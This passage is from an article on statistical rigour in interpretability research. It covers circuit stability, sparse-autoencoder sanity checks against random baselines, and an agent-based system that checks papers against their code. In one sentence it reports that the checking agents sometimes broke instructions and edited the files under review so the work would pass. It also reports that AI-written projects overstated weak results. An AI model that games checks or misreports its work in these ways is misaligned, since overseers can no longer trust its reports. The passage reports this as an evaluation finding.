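| Naming the recipient | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Later year | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Four of the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds or more of prompts, so a careful researcher would have rejected them whether or not they were stable. The GPT-2 circuits did much better on both agreement and stability.

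The average overlap rose to 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets, and to 0.80 when they reworded the prompts. This is odd, because new prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampling old ones. The Llama circuits for naming the recipient were also more faithful in the new datasets, and for the base model, disagreement fell from 66 per cent to 15. The two tests probably differed in more than the choice of prompts, so the overlap of 0.56 under resampling may overstate how much sampling alone matters.

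Changing the method had a larger effect. For the later-year behaviour in Llama 3.2 Instruct, one procedure found a circuit of 28 connections and another found a circuit of ten, with only three connections in common (an overlap of 0.086). The procedures differed only in how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for the original activations. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so there was almost no reason to prefer either on faithfulness. Five of the seven procedures tested on this behaviour produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 20 per cent of prompts, possibly because the score hardly depends on which connections are in the circuit. It would be useful to know how a random set of connections scores.

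But the circuits still overlapped far more than they would by chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections, and two random sets of 20 would share about 0.01 connections on average. Across 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small with different samples and methods, only 464 connections appeared, and one appeared in 91.5 per cent of the circuits.

The instability probably comes mostly from connections near the threshold. Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of about 5 per cent of the effect, which is precise enough to identify a strong connection. The faster approximation that most searches use was noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. A small error can move a borderline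 connection in or out of the circuit, so a published diagram is more reliable about the strongest connections than about exactly which weaker ones belong in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples to be called stable. Only one of the eight cases in the table meets this standard.

### Tests on random networks

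Some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Méloux and two of the same colleagues discussed such results in an earlier paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made versions with random weights, some with the same average and spread as the trained weights, and trained autoencoders on all of them. They then gave another language model the passages in which a dictionary entry was active and asked it to describe what the entry responded to. The score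 measured how well someone with only that description could tell whether a passage had the right tokens highlighted. (A language model did this part too.)

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's input with fresh noise, so the method can give low scores.

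A network with random weights still gives each word a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so a dictionary entry can respond to the word "Tuesday" and be correctly described that way. The description is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of what the network learned. If a high score is about equally probable for trained and random networks, its likelihood ratio for learned features is about 1.

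The features found in trained networks could still be real. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each entry responded to. In the trained model, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while entries in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few, even in later layers. Other kinds of evidence are unaffected. For instance, a random network can't name the recipient of a gift, so it has no circuit for that behaviour to compare with the trained network's.

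In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model intact. One of their tests picks the single dictionary entry that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it as a classifier. A dictionary with random, fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They attribute these results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of entries are bound to correlate with any concept.

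A random direction may happen to line up with a real difference between positive and negative reviews. It will then keep separating them in new reviews, so testing on fresh examples would not remove this kind of chance match. Fresh examples do expose the best of 16,000 unrelated features, because its correlation was an accident of the sample. To find out whether training the autoencoder helped, a reader needs to see how a random dictionary of the same size performs.

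### Test cases with known answers

Shared benchmarks expose many weak ideas in machine learning, even though selection can bias their results. Interpretability has no agreed score for whether someone has understood a network, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can attract follow-up work for years. Interpretability researchers who adopt the quick, informal statistics of the rest of machine learning therefore lack its main safeguard, shared benchmarks.

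One remedy is to build test cases with known answers. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked whether sparse autoencoders could recover them. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the rest 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. A researcher who checked only how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations would have judged all four reasonably successful.

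Researchers don't know for certain what a normally trained network has learned. They can know the answer if they force the network to use a particular algorithm, or make up the activations, but then the case may not resemble a real model. The features in this test, for example, were independent of one another, unlike features in language. Failing a test with a known answer is therefore stronger evidence against a method than passing it is evidence that the method works on real models.

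### Checking papers against their code

Interpretability papers often come with code and data, so a reader can also check whether the experiments match their description. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that does this. The agents read a paper, run its code, try to repeat its experiments and test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions as they go.

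The researchers tried the system on 30 projects, 20 written by AI agents and ten published by humans. The system found at least one reproducibility problem in 93 per cent of the projects, and at least one inconsistency between the claims, the plan and the evidence in 80 per cent. The most common inconsistency was that the main results had no measure of uncertainty, which was true of all 20 agent-written projects and four of the ten human ones.

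Some of the problems were serious. One AI-written report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2 per cent of the full model's. Another calculated its main correlation from the first 20 examples without mentioning this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so the undisclosed choice weakened the result. In one of the human projects, the code for two reported experiments was missing, which prevents a check but is only weak evidence that the results are wrong.

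Human reviewers went through the same questions and found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these, or 77 per cent, and reported another 51 that the humans had not. If all 51 were real, the humans missed 37 per cent of the known problems. If none were, 43 per cent of the system's reports were false alarms. The reviewers rated the system's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many of the 51 were real. But the three reviewers wrote the paper, and each project had only one reviewer.

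The scoring rule also favoured finding failures. Bai and colleagues ran the system three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. If a single run wrongly failed an item 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so 14 per cent of the time. The agents also made errors in the other direction. In early trials, they sometimes broke their instructions and edited the files they were checking in order to justify a pass.

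The system needed the code to judge projects well. Agreement with the human reviewers was above 80 per cent for the full system but fell to about 45 per cent on average when it could read only the report. Running the code, however, tests only the analysis in the paper and misses any that the researchers tried and dropped. The AI-written projects included the original plan, which made it possible for a checker to notice if the agent had switched methods without saying so.

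### Exploration and large effects

Strict rules about selection could do harm if researchers applied them during exploration. Researchers can't preregister a hypothesis about a mechanism they haven't imagined, and searching through thousands of features is a sensible way to get ideas. The search becomes a problem only when the paper presents the best result as if it came from a single test. Interpretability researchers can explore first and confirm later more easily than most scientists, because they can rerun the same unchanged network on as many new prompts as they like.

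Some results are too large for selection to explain. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 98 per cent of the time, and ablating one feature reduces this to 5 per cent. If ablating unrelated features changes accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest change among 16,000 of them would be about 4 points, so choosing the best feature cannot produce a drop of 93 points. A p-value or an estimate of how many features the authors tried would add little here.

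An ablation may have a large effect simply because it broke the model. A few components matter for almost everything a network does, so the effects of ablation don't follow a bell curve. A search for the largest effect will tend to find those components. Researchers can guard against this by ablating random parts of the same size and testing unrelated abilities. In one of the AI-written projects that Bai and colleagues checked, ablating the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

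A more specific intervention is harder to explain away. One standard test replaces some of the values of a model's features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the chosen features represent a city's country and nothing else, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Breaking the model would not have that effect. Even then, the result supports only the claim that those features influence the answer about the country, and the paper's label for them may be broader.

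### One claim worked through

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports in its summary that, on causal editing tests such as the Paris test, a baseline with partly random directions scored 0.73 and a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72. Does the experiment justify concluding that causal editing does not detect whether an autoencoder has learned anything, and could selection have produced the result?

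The main baseline, which Korznikov and colleagues call "soft-frozen", starts with random directions that can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones.) This leaves more room for learning than it seems to. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can combine 0.8 parts random start with 0.6 parts learned direction, and so have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, the best match to that feature among 73,728 purely random directions would be only about 0.09.

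The paper also reports two stricter baselines, which did worse:

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different designs of autoencoder.)

The team may have fixed the 0.8 limit before seeing any scores, or chosen it afterwards because it gave a match. Choosing it afterwards would make a match easy to get, because a loose enough limit makes the baseline an ordinary autoencoder. The team explains in the paper that the idea came from noticing that directions stay close to their starting points during normal training, and also reports tests of other limits. These tests show that the team saw results for several limits, but they don't show in what order. A reader might put the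 chance that the limit was chosen afterwards at 60 per cent.

If causal editing detects learning, the soft-frozen baseline might match the trained autoencoder 30 per cent of the time with a limit fixed in advance, and 90 per cent of the time with a limit chosen afterwards. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 66 per cent. If causal editing doesn't detect learning, a match is about 95 per cent likely either way. These rough guesses give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of the claim that the test doesn't detect learning.

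The stricter baselines count against that claim, since they should have matched too if it were true. But they may have failed because they reconstruct activations badly. An autoencoder that does so will disrupt the model when it writes the edited activations back, whatever its features represent. If a gap of this size is 80 per cent likely when the test detects learning and 30 per cent likely when it doesn't, the combined ratio is 1.4 × 0.3/0.8, or about 0.54. A reader who began at even odds then ends with a 35 per cent probability that causal editing fails to detect learning.

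She could ask the team when it chose the limit. An answer of "in advance" would raise the probability to 54 per cent, and "afterwards" would lower it to 28 per cent. She would learn more by checking whether the soft-frozen autoencoder had learned the same features as a trained one. For each direction in a trained autoencoder, she would find the most similar soft-frozen direction and see whether the similarity was nearer to 0.6 or to 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their models the same random start, which would create similarities unrelated to learning, so the trained autoencoder would need a different one. She would also need to compare two ordinary autoencoders with different starts in the same way, since they can learn different features too.

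If causal editing detects learning, the soft-frozen baseline presumably did well because it had learned real features, so close matches might be 80 per cent likely. If it doesn't, they might be only 20 per cent likely. Finding matches would lower the probability that causal editing doesn't detect learning from 35 to 12 per cent, and finding none would raise it to 68 per cent. These shifts are about twice as large as those she could get from learning when the team chose its limit.
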